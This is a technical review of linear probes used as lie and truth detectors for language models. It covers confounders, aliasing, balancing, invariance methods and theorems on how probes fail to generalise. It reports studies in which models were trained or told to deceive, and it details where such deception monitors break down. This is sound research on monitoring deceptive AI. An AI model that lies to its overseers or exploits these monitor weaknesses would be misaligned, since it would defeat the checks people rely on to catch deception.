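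Aliasing can also be partial. The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues learn whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception. If a model writes its own answers, half of them under each instruction, the instruction label agrees with actual lying at a rate of

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of lies under that instruction. In rival conversations, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under an honest instruction and 68.8% under a deceptive one, so the two labels agreed in 78.5% of cases. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions perfectly, which made the aliasing complete.

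A developer can also use the agreement rate to estimate how much data to collect. To get an average of 25 conversations in which the labels disagree, the developer needs 100 conversations if the labels agree 75% of the time, 500 if they agree 95% of the time, and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time. A model that follows instructions very reliably is therefore a poor source of training data for separating lies from deceptive instructions.

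### Training on allies and rivals together

Jayabahu addresses this by fitting the truth probe on both kinds of conversation. The answer symbol could also be a confounder, because a model that outputs "1" to an ally is also reporting that the bit is 1. To remove this confounder, the prompt assigns a letter to each value and changes the assignment in every conversation.

The table gives AUROCs for the secret bit at the final layer, on rival conversations that neither probe saw in training.

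| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, told to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
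| Llama 3.1 8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models were also trained with rewards, but they learned to give rivals one fixed answer, which is false about half the time. Their ally-only probes did not invert. Perfect aliasing means the training labels can't determine what the probe measures, and it doesn't predict which of the two readings will fit new data better.

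The bit equals the prescribed answer for one listener role and its opposite for the other. No linear function of the answer and the role can express this exclusive-or, so the mixed probe cannot rely on those two alone. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed direction and the old one was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the mixed direction is not simply the old one reversed.

The mixed probe had roughly 700 training examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. More ally conversations would not have resolved the ambiguity, because the labels would still coincide, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating them. It also relies on labelled deceptive examples, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

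A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma 2 9B model told to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 by layer 24. It could read a stated bit by layer 4, so the delay makes direct copying unlikely in that case. On the same task, the probe reached only 0.872 and 0.958 in two evaluations of Llama 3.1 8B. Three attempts failed to train a model with rewards to deceive selectively about an inferred bit.

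The inferred-bit task is a second example of aliasing. When every training prompt used a "more than" rule, the bit always matched whether the first quantity was larger. At layers 16 and 20, a probe trained on these prompts scored 1.000 on new prompts with the same rule and 0.000 when the rule was "fewer than". Training on both rules removed this shortcut, and the resulting probe scored 0.984 at layer 28 on prompts about different subjects.

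### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often fit a new probe for every model or prompt they compare. Jayabahu shows that this can make a model appear to have changed internally. The experiment used 15 versions of a system prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B how to treat rivals. With a new ally-only probe for each version, the truth AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under one version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

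The earlier example, in which two probes scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations, comes from one of these prompts. The first probe was refitted and the second was frozen. Differences in the model's behavior didn't explain the spread in scores. The model lied to rivals at nearly the same rate under two of the prompts, 80.3% and 80.5%, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can fail on a new task even when its training data balances one confounder. Jayabahu trained mixed probes on a stated-bit task whose data separated truth from the prescribed answer, then froze them and applied them to the inferred-bit task on a reward-trained Gemma 2 9B. Their score fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred-bit task reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was available but the old direction did not capture it.

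A refitted probe tests whether a linear direction for the concept exists in the new setting, while a frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works. Deployed monitors are normally frozen, so the frozen probe is the relevant test of their reliability.

### Diversity without a list of confounders

Jayabahu knew which confounder to separate from truth. A developer who doesn't know the confounder might train on many different datasets and hope that their confounders cancel out.

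Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama 2 7B in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54.4% of answers in eight other datasets, where chance is 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds of task. Accuracy rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for the difference of means, compared with 64.8% for asking the model directly whether an answer was correct.

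Variety mattered much more than volume: ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. A simple model can explain this. Suppose the difference of means in dataset k is c + nₖ, where c is the part all datasets share and nₖ is specific to one of them. Pooling m datasets of equal size gives

c + (n₁ + … + nₘ)/m.

If the dataset-specific parts nₖ have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of datasets. With 41 datasets, the average would be about a sixth as long as a typical nₖ. Adding examples to one dataset gives a more precise estimate of its nₖ but doesn't remove it.

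By the same reasoning, a confounder that all the datasets share will stay in c. In Liu and colleagues' data, the correct answers to many questions came from the original datasets, while GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false ones, so a probe could partly distinguish the two sources in both the training and test data. The probes' accuracy of about 70% is also far below what monitoring requires. They combined selected attention-head outputs from several layers rather than using one residual-stream activation.

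The data in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) varied in subject but needed to vary in prompt format. Probes trained on lies about geography, science or history each scored an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two subjects. But every lie came from the same role-play template, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

Who wrote the text is another potential confounder. Probe datasets are often off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not write the replies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) suggests that activations could differ when the model chooses to lie instead of reproducing existing text. To get closer to the model's own behavior, the study prompted it for pairs of truthful and deceptive replies and had another language model check them, which gave a verified pair for about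 90% of the prompts. Even these replies are not fully on-policy, because the prompts asked for deception.

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Jayabahu describes a related test by Panfilov and colleagues, who trained probes on instructed, off-policy lies and applied them to models fine-tuned to deceive without instructions. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers in one model but failed in another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged.

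### What the benchmarks compare

Evidence that ordinary training is hard to beat comes mostly from image classification. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed and compared nine methods on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks. No method beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary, colored digits | IRM, colored digits |
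|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The averages mix two kinds of dataset. In six of the seven, the environments change how the images look, for example from photographs to cartoons, but probably not how the relevant features relate to the label. Only colored digits was built so that this relation changes between environments, which is the problem IRM was designed for. IRM did far better there, but only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment. DomainBed therefore gives little evidence against IRM as an objective, but it confirms that IRM is hard to tune.

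Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly credit data augmentation for the strong performance of ordinary training. They describe it as a way to remove features. For example, randomly changing the colors in an image makes color less useful for prediction. Augmentation resembles balancing because the developer decides in advance which feature the model should not rely on.

Later comparisons mostly agree. On chest X-rays, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found no method that consistently outperformed ordinary training. Stronger invariance penalties could reduce accuracy when the test environment wasn't really different from the training data. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects similar results, including one where ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization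 via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports first or second place for its new method on the real-image datasets, but it used data from the test environment to choose settings.

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) is closer to probing because it trains classifiers on features from a network already trained in the ordinary way. It reports an average accuracy across five image datasets of 62.0% for ordinary training and 60.1% for IRM. DomainNet alone accounts for the gap, with 33.5% for ordinary training and 22.7% for IRM. On the other four datasets, ordinary training averages 69.2% and IRM 69.5%.

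Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They recommend relying on the benchmark most similar to the problem. For lie detectors, that would be one with frozen language-model activations and a confounder whose link to the label changes. The experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues fit this description, and IRMv1 outperformed its competitor in all of them when that link was reversed. But the competitor was trained on the unbalanced data, so the results don't show whether balancing would have worked as well.

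### Direct tests of balancing

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested a procedure nearly the same as fitting a balanced probe. They trained an image network to distinguish water birds from land birds, using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. This rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

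They therefore refitted only the last layer and kept the rest of the network frozen, using logistic regression on a small set of images in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated. This matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several benchmarks. The result supports the idea that a representation can contain useful directions even when the original classifier doesn't use them.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) trained whole networks on two image and two text datasets, after discarding examples until every combination of class and confounder was equally common. This raised the average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets from 73.5% to 78.8%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, reached 80.5%, but its lead came from one text dataset, MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and balancing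 scored 68.9%.

All the methods needed examples with confounder labels to choose their settings. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, the balanced method's result dropped by 10.4 points and ordinary training's by 15.6. A developer who balances the training data therefore still needs a validation set in which the concept and the confounder disagree.

Other work shows that balancing can fail. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer refitting to medical data and found that it improved performance on the worst groups but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that in many cases balancing a dataset does not remove only the unwanted dependency from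 the causal graph, and that it can also interfere with regularization. Schrouff and colleagues recommend working out the causal graph first, which requires even more knowledge than listing the confounders.

### Does the developer have to know the confounder?

Proponents of invariance reply that researchers can't balance a confounder they haven't thought of, and that IRM doesn't need confounder labels. Variations on the two-bit example show that how much this helps depends on how the environments differ.

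| Error rate of "as instructed" in the two environments | Ordinary training relies on | IRM relies on | Balancing with labels for "as instructed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | mostly "as instructed" | "true" | "true" |
| 10% and 10% | mostly "as instructed" | mostly "as instructed" | "true" |
| 10% and 90% | "true" | "true" | "true" |
| 0% and 0% | "as instructed" | "as instructed" | impossible, no conflicting examples |

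The first row is the only case where IRM succeeds but ordinary training or ignorance of the confounder would lead to failure. In the second row, the confounder looks as stable as the concept, so someone has to identify it. In the third, equal amounts of data from the two environments already balance the confounder, even if nobody knows about it. The last row is a case of perfect aliasing.

The balance doesn't have to be exact. Under logistic loss, a bit with error rate e moves the log-odds up or down by ln((1 − e)/e). For "true", this is 1.10. Suppose we add a third environment of equal size to those in the first row. If "as instructed" is wrong 30% of the time there, its pooled error rate is 20% and its contribution is 1.39, so it still decides the prediction. If it is wrong 80% of the time there, its contribution falls to 0.55, and "true" decides the prediction.

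Experiments on colored digits show the same pattern. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding an environment where color matched the label 70% of the time left the baseline methods' worst accuracy far below their typical accuracy. Adding one where color mismatched the label 80% of the time brought the two much closer. Ordinary training therefore needs data in which the confounder's correlation with the label is reversed, while IRM can in principle work when the correlation differs only in strength.

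Pooling data from many environments can still favor an unstable rule. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two candidate classifiers. One has an error rate of 30% everywhere, and the other has 0% in half the environments and 50% in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. Adding a strong enough penalty on unequal losses would lead training to select the first.

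If the data don't come with environments, the developer has to create them. *ZIN* (2022) describes a method that learns to divide examples into groups that make the invariance penalty as large as possible. It divides them using auxiliary information about each example, so the developer still has to collect variables related to how the confounder varies. For a lie detector, these might be the persona, the topic or the system prompt.

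Both approaches also need examples of lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that a few may be enough if honest examples are plentiful. They used 1 to 10 dishonest answers from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Training the five best probes with 340 honest answers, instead of matching the number of dishonest ones, raised AUROC by an average of 0.055. But this only adds honest examples. If all the honest examples are obedient and all the lies are disobedient, adding thousands more of the same honest examples won't remove the aliasing between honesty and obedience, whereas adding a few obedient lies would begin to reduce it.

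## The case that no single stable direction exists

Invariance methods and balanced training both assume that the activations contain one direction for the concept, which can be found with a better objective or better data. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. Some argue that a language model has no single notion of truth, so the direction for a correct sum may be largely unrelated to the direction for a correct date. Others argue that even if the model has a single notion, we can't tell from a probe whether it has found truth or something correlated with it. Both doubts could also apply to harm, but the studies below concern truth.

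### Correctness across tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes that detect errors transfer between ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely, and labelled each answer correct or wrong. The probe read the activation at the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. It worked well when trained and tested on the same dataset. On Mistral 7B Instruct, reading the answer token instead of the last token of the reply raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

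Most probes trained on one dataset and tested on another also scored above 0.5. But a baseline that used only the lowest output score the model gave to any token in its answer, not its internal activations, usually did about as well. The transferred probes may therefore have detected little more than the model's confidence, which is already visible in its output. They beat the baseline mostly on pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

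Their scoring favored the probes. They recorded the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a completely inverted probe counted as perfect transfer, even though a deployed monitor's inverted scores would not be corrected this way.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic regression probe to each of seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and compared the weight vectors. In the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Two trivia datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Across all pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, measured as a probe's AUROC relative to that of a probe trained on the target dataset. They also fitted sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and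 most pairs of these shared less than 15% of their nonzero coordinates.

Even probes trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and a more flexible detector that combined 16 small neural networks did no better. Azizian and colleagues then tried to set a threshold at which a probe would endorse at most 30% of the wrong answers in an unseen task. The most cautious method endorsed only 9% of the wrong answers on average, but it also endorsed only 24% of the correct ones, compared with 52% for an ordinary probe.

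More recent work supports the geometric finding. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from school science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most similarities were within 0.17 of zero.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these cosines. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5 7B typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584 ≈ 0.017 in absolute value, so 0.3 is far higher than unrelated directions would give. Cosine also counts coordinates that barely affect the scores. For example, the weight vectors (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, but if the second coordinate is almost constant across activations, both probes rank the answers the same way. This may be one reason the correlation of 0.59 accounts for only 35% of the variation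 in transfer.

A more basic problem is that both studies predict whether the model's own answer is correct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) distinguishes this from whether a statement in the input is true. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training data, it need not represent the resulting answer as false. A probe trained on such errors may instead learn what makes questions hard, such as large numbers in arithmetic or obscure names in trivia. These signs of difficulty would differ between tasks even if the model had a single truth direction. A lie detector has to work when the model represents its own answer as false, and ordinary mistakes provide only indirect evidence about those cases.

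### Changes in wording and context

A direction might also fail within a single task. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation. They then measured each altered statement's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Unlike in most transfer studies, they refitted each probe on the altered text, so poor performance can't be explained by a direction fitted only to the original statements.

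One study tested over 2,000 probes on ten models. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and separation fell as perplexity rose. The decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, with a fitted slope of −1.53, and nearly flat for Gemma 3 4B, at −0.07. The decline was no gentler when the test included only exam questions that the model normally answered correctly. Translation into French and Spanish lowered the AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity.

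Haller and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each statement was true. For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements, the performance of this method declined faster than that of the linear probe. The model seems to have become worse at judging the altered statements, rather than storing the same judgement in another direction. An invariance method can't recover a judgement that the model no longer makes. It is unclear how often this would happen in deployment, since users rarely write with heavy punctuation noise. Negation had little effect on the refitted nonlinear probes, which suggests that the well-known failures on negated statements come from the trained probe rather than from the model.

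Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, kept the statement the same and changed the text before it. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises are about the northern hemisphere and winter. A probe's truth score for the answer "June" should fall after those premises and stay the same after unrelated ones.

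A logistic regression probe trained on Llama 2 7B without any premises gave answers to a set of science questions an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. These changes are appropriate, because new evidence should affect a judgement of truth. But random characters in place of the premises moved the probability 1.04 times as far on average as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. When the training data included premises, these ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58. So part of the instability came from the narrow training data, although much of it remained.

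In another experiment, Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise's activations along the probe's direction in Llama 2 13B. This lowered the probabilities of conclusions that follow from the premise, by up to about ten percentage points. The result counts against the most extreme scepticism, because the model's later processing evidently depends on something the direction captures.

Context can also seem to rotate the direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, took the difference between a model's activations before a true and a false completion of the same statement, and called this vector v. They measured the angle between its versions with and without context:

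θ = arccos( v_with · v_without / (‖v_with‖ ‖v_without‖) ).

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal in early layers. The angle between them was much smaller in the middle layers but never reached zero. The angle was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training than when the context agreed with it.

These angles probably overstate how far a probe's direction would turn. Adarsh and colleagues calculated an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles, whereas a probe averages over statements first. Suppose each v is the sum of a shared vector c and an unrelated vector of the same length that changes with the context. The angle for a typical statement would be 60°, even though the average direction, c, had not moved.

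### Truth or something that goes along with it

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, assume that models have beliefs and ask whether a probe could identify them. They rebuilt an earlier truth probe on LLaMA 30B, training it on statements about six subjects and testing it on statements about another subject. It classified 69% to 97% of the new statements correctly, but often did worse than chance on negated ones.

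Training the probe on more examples of negation would help, but "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" argues that the underlying problem would remain. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they can establish. Many other properties match those labels, including "true and commonly believed", "true and verifiable" and "accepted by the scientific community".

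Some of these alternatives are ordinary confounders. To separate "true" from "true and commonly believed", a developer can add surprising facts that experts have confirmed. But "true" and "true and verifiable" differ only on true statements that nobody can verify, and nobody can label those. The two properties therefore have the same labels in every dataset anyone could build. This is the perfect aliasing from Jayabahu's game, except that it holds in all environments at once, so neither balancing nor an invariance penalty can remove it. The problem would matter most for a model that knows more than the people overseeing it. The objection assumes that the model represents such a property about as clearly as truth, which experiments would have to test.

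Methods without labels have a similar weakness. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to give them probabilities that sum to 1. It minimizes the average of

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where the second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Truth satisfies this condition, but so does "most people believe this", as long as people have a settled opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on simple statements and their negations. The loss was as low as 0.003, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers they reported, the probe had simply learned which sentence contained the negation.

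Even accurate predictions don't prove that a probe reads a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann say an activation pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can sometimes be wrong. A high AUROC is evidence only for the first requirement.

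Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use other features even when the concept alone would give perfect accuracy. Their proof applies to classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Logistic regression without regularization approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

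Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes truth and the second encodes something else. Two true answers have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two false ones have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates them perfectly, and the second matches the label only half the time. But the maximum-margin direction is (0.5, 0.5), which weights both coordinates equally, because using the second coordinate moves the two answers closest to the boundary farther from it and increases the margin from 1 to 1.41. A new true answer at (1, −1) and a new false one at (−1, 1) would both score 0 along this direction, although the first coordinate still separates them.

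The theorem requires the other features to separate the examples nearest the boundary of the concept-only classifier. Activations almost always meet this condition when there are thousands of coordinates and only a few hundred examples, because some combination of coordinates will fit nearly any labels. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight the other features receive, which depends on the fitting method. On these four points, logistic regression with the penalty ½‖w‖² gives about (0.92, 0.30), while the difference of means gives (4, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. So balancing a confounder across the labels doesn't always keep logistic regression from using it, even when it does for a simpler probe.

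To better test whether a probe reads a model's beliefs, researchers need to know those beliefs independently of the probe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Activation probes worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lying, but their performance dropped sharply on the trained models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

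### Not found or not there

The main reply to the evidence from transfer is that a probe can fail on a new task because its training data led it to the wrong direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* and report that a probe trained on all their domains together performed well on each.

Success on jointly trained domains isn't conclusive, however, as a simple model shows. Suppose each task has a coordinate of its own, where correct answers average +3 and incorrect ones −3. In one version, the tasks have nothing else in common. In the other, they also share a coordinate where correct answers average +1 and incorrect ones −1. Every coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, difference-of-means probes would give these results:

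| | Nothing shared | Weak shared coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between probes for two tasks | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC, one-task probe on its own task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, one-task probe on another task | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, seven-task probe on those seven tasks | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, six-task probe on a new task | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, 41-task probe on a new task | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the second version, a probe trained on m tasks has an AUROC of Φ(√(2m/(m + 9))) on a new one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As m grows, this approaches 0.92, the AUROC of the shared coordinate alone. So the cosine can be nearly zero even when a useful shared direction exists. Conversely, a joint probe can do well on all its training tasks by adding directions that have nothing in common.

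Azizian and colleagues observed something close to this. A probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, and so did the plain sum of those seven. They also tried to build a good probe for each task by combining the other six, but the result did worse than a probe trained on the task itself. They take this as direct evidence of orthogonality, but the same shortfall would occur in both columns, since the best such combination in the second has an AUROC of 0.81 rather than 1.00.

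*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares two ways of separating true from false statements in Qwen2.5 1.5B. On a mixture of two datasets, the main axis of the differences between true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.841 for a logistic regression. Vicidomini attributes the gap to a truth direction that varies with the material. But the logistic regression also scores activations along a single direction, so the result mainly shows that the first method found a worse direction.

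The bottom two rows of the table suggest a better test, which is to hold out whole tasks and see whether accuracy on them improves as the number of training tasks grows. If accuracy stays at chance while a probe fitted directly to each new task succeeds, the tasks probably use different directions. If it keeps rising, the tasks share something that training on fewer tasks had missed. Liu and colleagues' results look more like the second case, since accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was much higher with 41 training datasets than with one, although the shared part could partly reflect who wrote the answers.

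If even a linear probe refitted on plenty of examples can't separate the classes, researchers should test whether the model can make the judgement at all. If its behavior shows that it can, the information may be in another layer or token, or in a form that no linear probe can detect.

To test whether a shared direction represents truth, researchers would also have to intervene on it in tasks that were not used to find it, and check that the model's judgements change as expected. Erasing the direction and observing a change in behavior is weaker evidence, because erasure can affect other concepts too. Kumar and colleagues found that probe-based erasure also removed features of correlated concepts, and removed more of them as the correlation increased.

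## How many environments do the guarantees require?

Even if a model's activations contain a stable direction for truth, an invariance method is only guaranteed to find it if the training environments differ in enough ways to rule out every other direction. Two environments were enough in the two-bit example because it had a single confounder. But an activation has thousands of coordinates, and many could carry something that correlates with truth in the training data. Several theorems relate the number of environments needed to the number of confounders, and most are discouraging for a developer with a handful of datasets.

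### The threshold for linear features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze a model in which a label y is +1 with some fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Given the label, two groups of features follow normal distributions:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

The invariant features z_c have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The d_e environmental features z_e have a mean and variance that depend on the environment, so their link to the label can weaken or reverse. The learner receives x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information. For a lie detector, z_c would be the part of the activation that tracks truth, and z_e would include obedience, tone and anything else that correlates with truth in only some contexts. The analysis assumes unlimited examples from each environment,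 so any failure comes from the objective, not a shortage of data.

The first result concerns linear f and linear representations. If the number of environments E is greater than d_e, every useful solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases such as repeated environments. If E is at most d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant classifier. IRM minimizes training loss subject to its constraint, so in this second case it does not select an invariant classifier.

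For example, let truth be one coordinate c with mean y, and let obedience o and brevity b be two confounders. All three have variance 1, and the classes are equally common. In environment A, the means of o and b are 1.5y and 0.5y. In environment B, they are 0.5y and 1.5y. Each confounder's link to the label differs between A and B, so IRM rejects it. But the sum o + b has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments. The best classifier on the sum therefore has log-odds of 2(o + b) in both, and the sum passes as invariant.

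| Score | Accuracy in A and B | Accuracy if both confounders reverse |
|---|---|---|
| c | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| o + b | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| c + o + b | 95.8% | 28.2% |

IRM selects c + o + b, the same score that ordinary training on the pooled data selects, so the invariance constraint has no effect. Adding a third environment in which o has mean y and b has mean 0 would make IRM select only c, because the best classifier on o + b there has log-odds of 1(o + b) instead of 2(o + b). Ordinary training would keep using the confounders, because they still predict the label on average.

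The example also illustrates Rosenfeld and colleagues' second result. When E is at most d_e, a permitted solution can use only environmental features and still make fewer training errors than the best invariant classifier, as o + b does here. It makes fewer errors in every environment where the combined confounders separate the classes more clearly than the invariant features do, provided the classes are not too unbalanced. Low training loss and a satisfied constraint are therefore no evidence that a probe reads truth at all.

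### Counting equations

The threshold follows from counting. Take a linear probe with weights v_c on the invariant features and v_e on the environmental ones, and suppose that all variances are 1 and the classes are balanced. The IRM condition is that rescaling the score would not lower the loss in any environment. For normal distributions, this means that twice the score's mean equals its variance:

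2(v_c·μ_c + v_e·μ_e) = ‖v_c‖² + ‖v_e‖² in every environment e.

Only μ_e changes between environments. Subtracting the equation for environment 1 from the others leaves

v_e·(μ_e − μ₁) = 0 for e = 2, …, E.

These are E − 1 equations for d_e unknown weights. If the differences between the means are independent, v_e must be zero once E − 1 reaches d_e. With fewer environments, some nonzero v_e always satisfies the equations.

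Each Qwen2.5 7B activation has 3,584 dimensions. If one dimension tracks truth and the other 3,583 could all carry confounders, ten environments give nine equations and leave 3,574 dimensions of v_e unconstrained. An older theorem from Arjovsky and colleagues requires even more environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues summarize the requirement as roughly d − r + d/r, where d is the dimension of the data and r is the rank of the representation. For a probe with a single output, r is 1, so the theorem requires roughly 7,167 environments.

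Rosenfeld and colleagues found the predicted jump in IRM's performance in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and 99.8% using the environmental ones. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as badly as ordinary training when the confounders reversed, although it occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six. With more than six, it did far better. But training was unstable, and IRM often reached the same solution as ordinary training unless the penalty and learning rate were carefully tuned. The theorem describes the best solution to the objective, but an optimizer may fail to find it even with enough environments.

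V-REx and similar penalties don't avoid the threshold, since Rosenfeld and colleagues extend each of their results to them.

### Non-linear probes can hide the problem

A few extra environments would not constrain a linear probe enough, and the third result suggests that a more flexible probe would make the problem worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear representation that outputs only the invariant features near the training data, inside a ball around each environment's mean. Everywhere else, it outputs all the features, and the classifier on top of it is the one from ordinary training.

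On the training data, this is almost indistinguishable from the right answer. With equal variances of 1, the fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, that is fewer than four examples in a million. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it hardly registers the difference. In a new environment far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the predictor becomes the ordinary one. If the confounders also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on almost every example.

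The theorem shows that such a solution exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that it also relies on environments that barely overlap. A linear probe cannot switch its behavior between regions, so this failure is a reason to keep probes linear, or at least not to assume that the linear guarantee holds for a small neural network.

### A false solution in the two-bit problem

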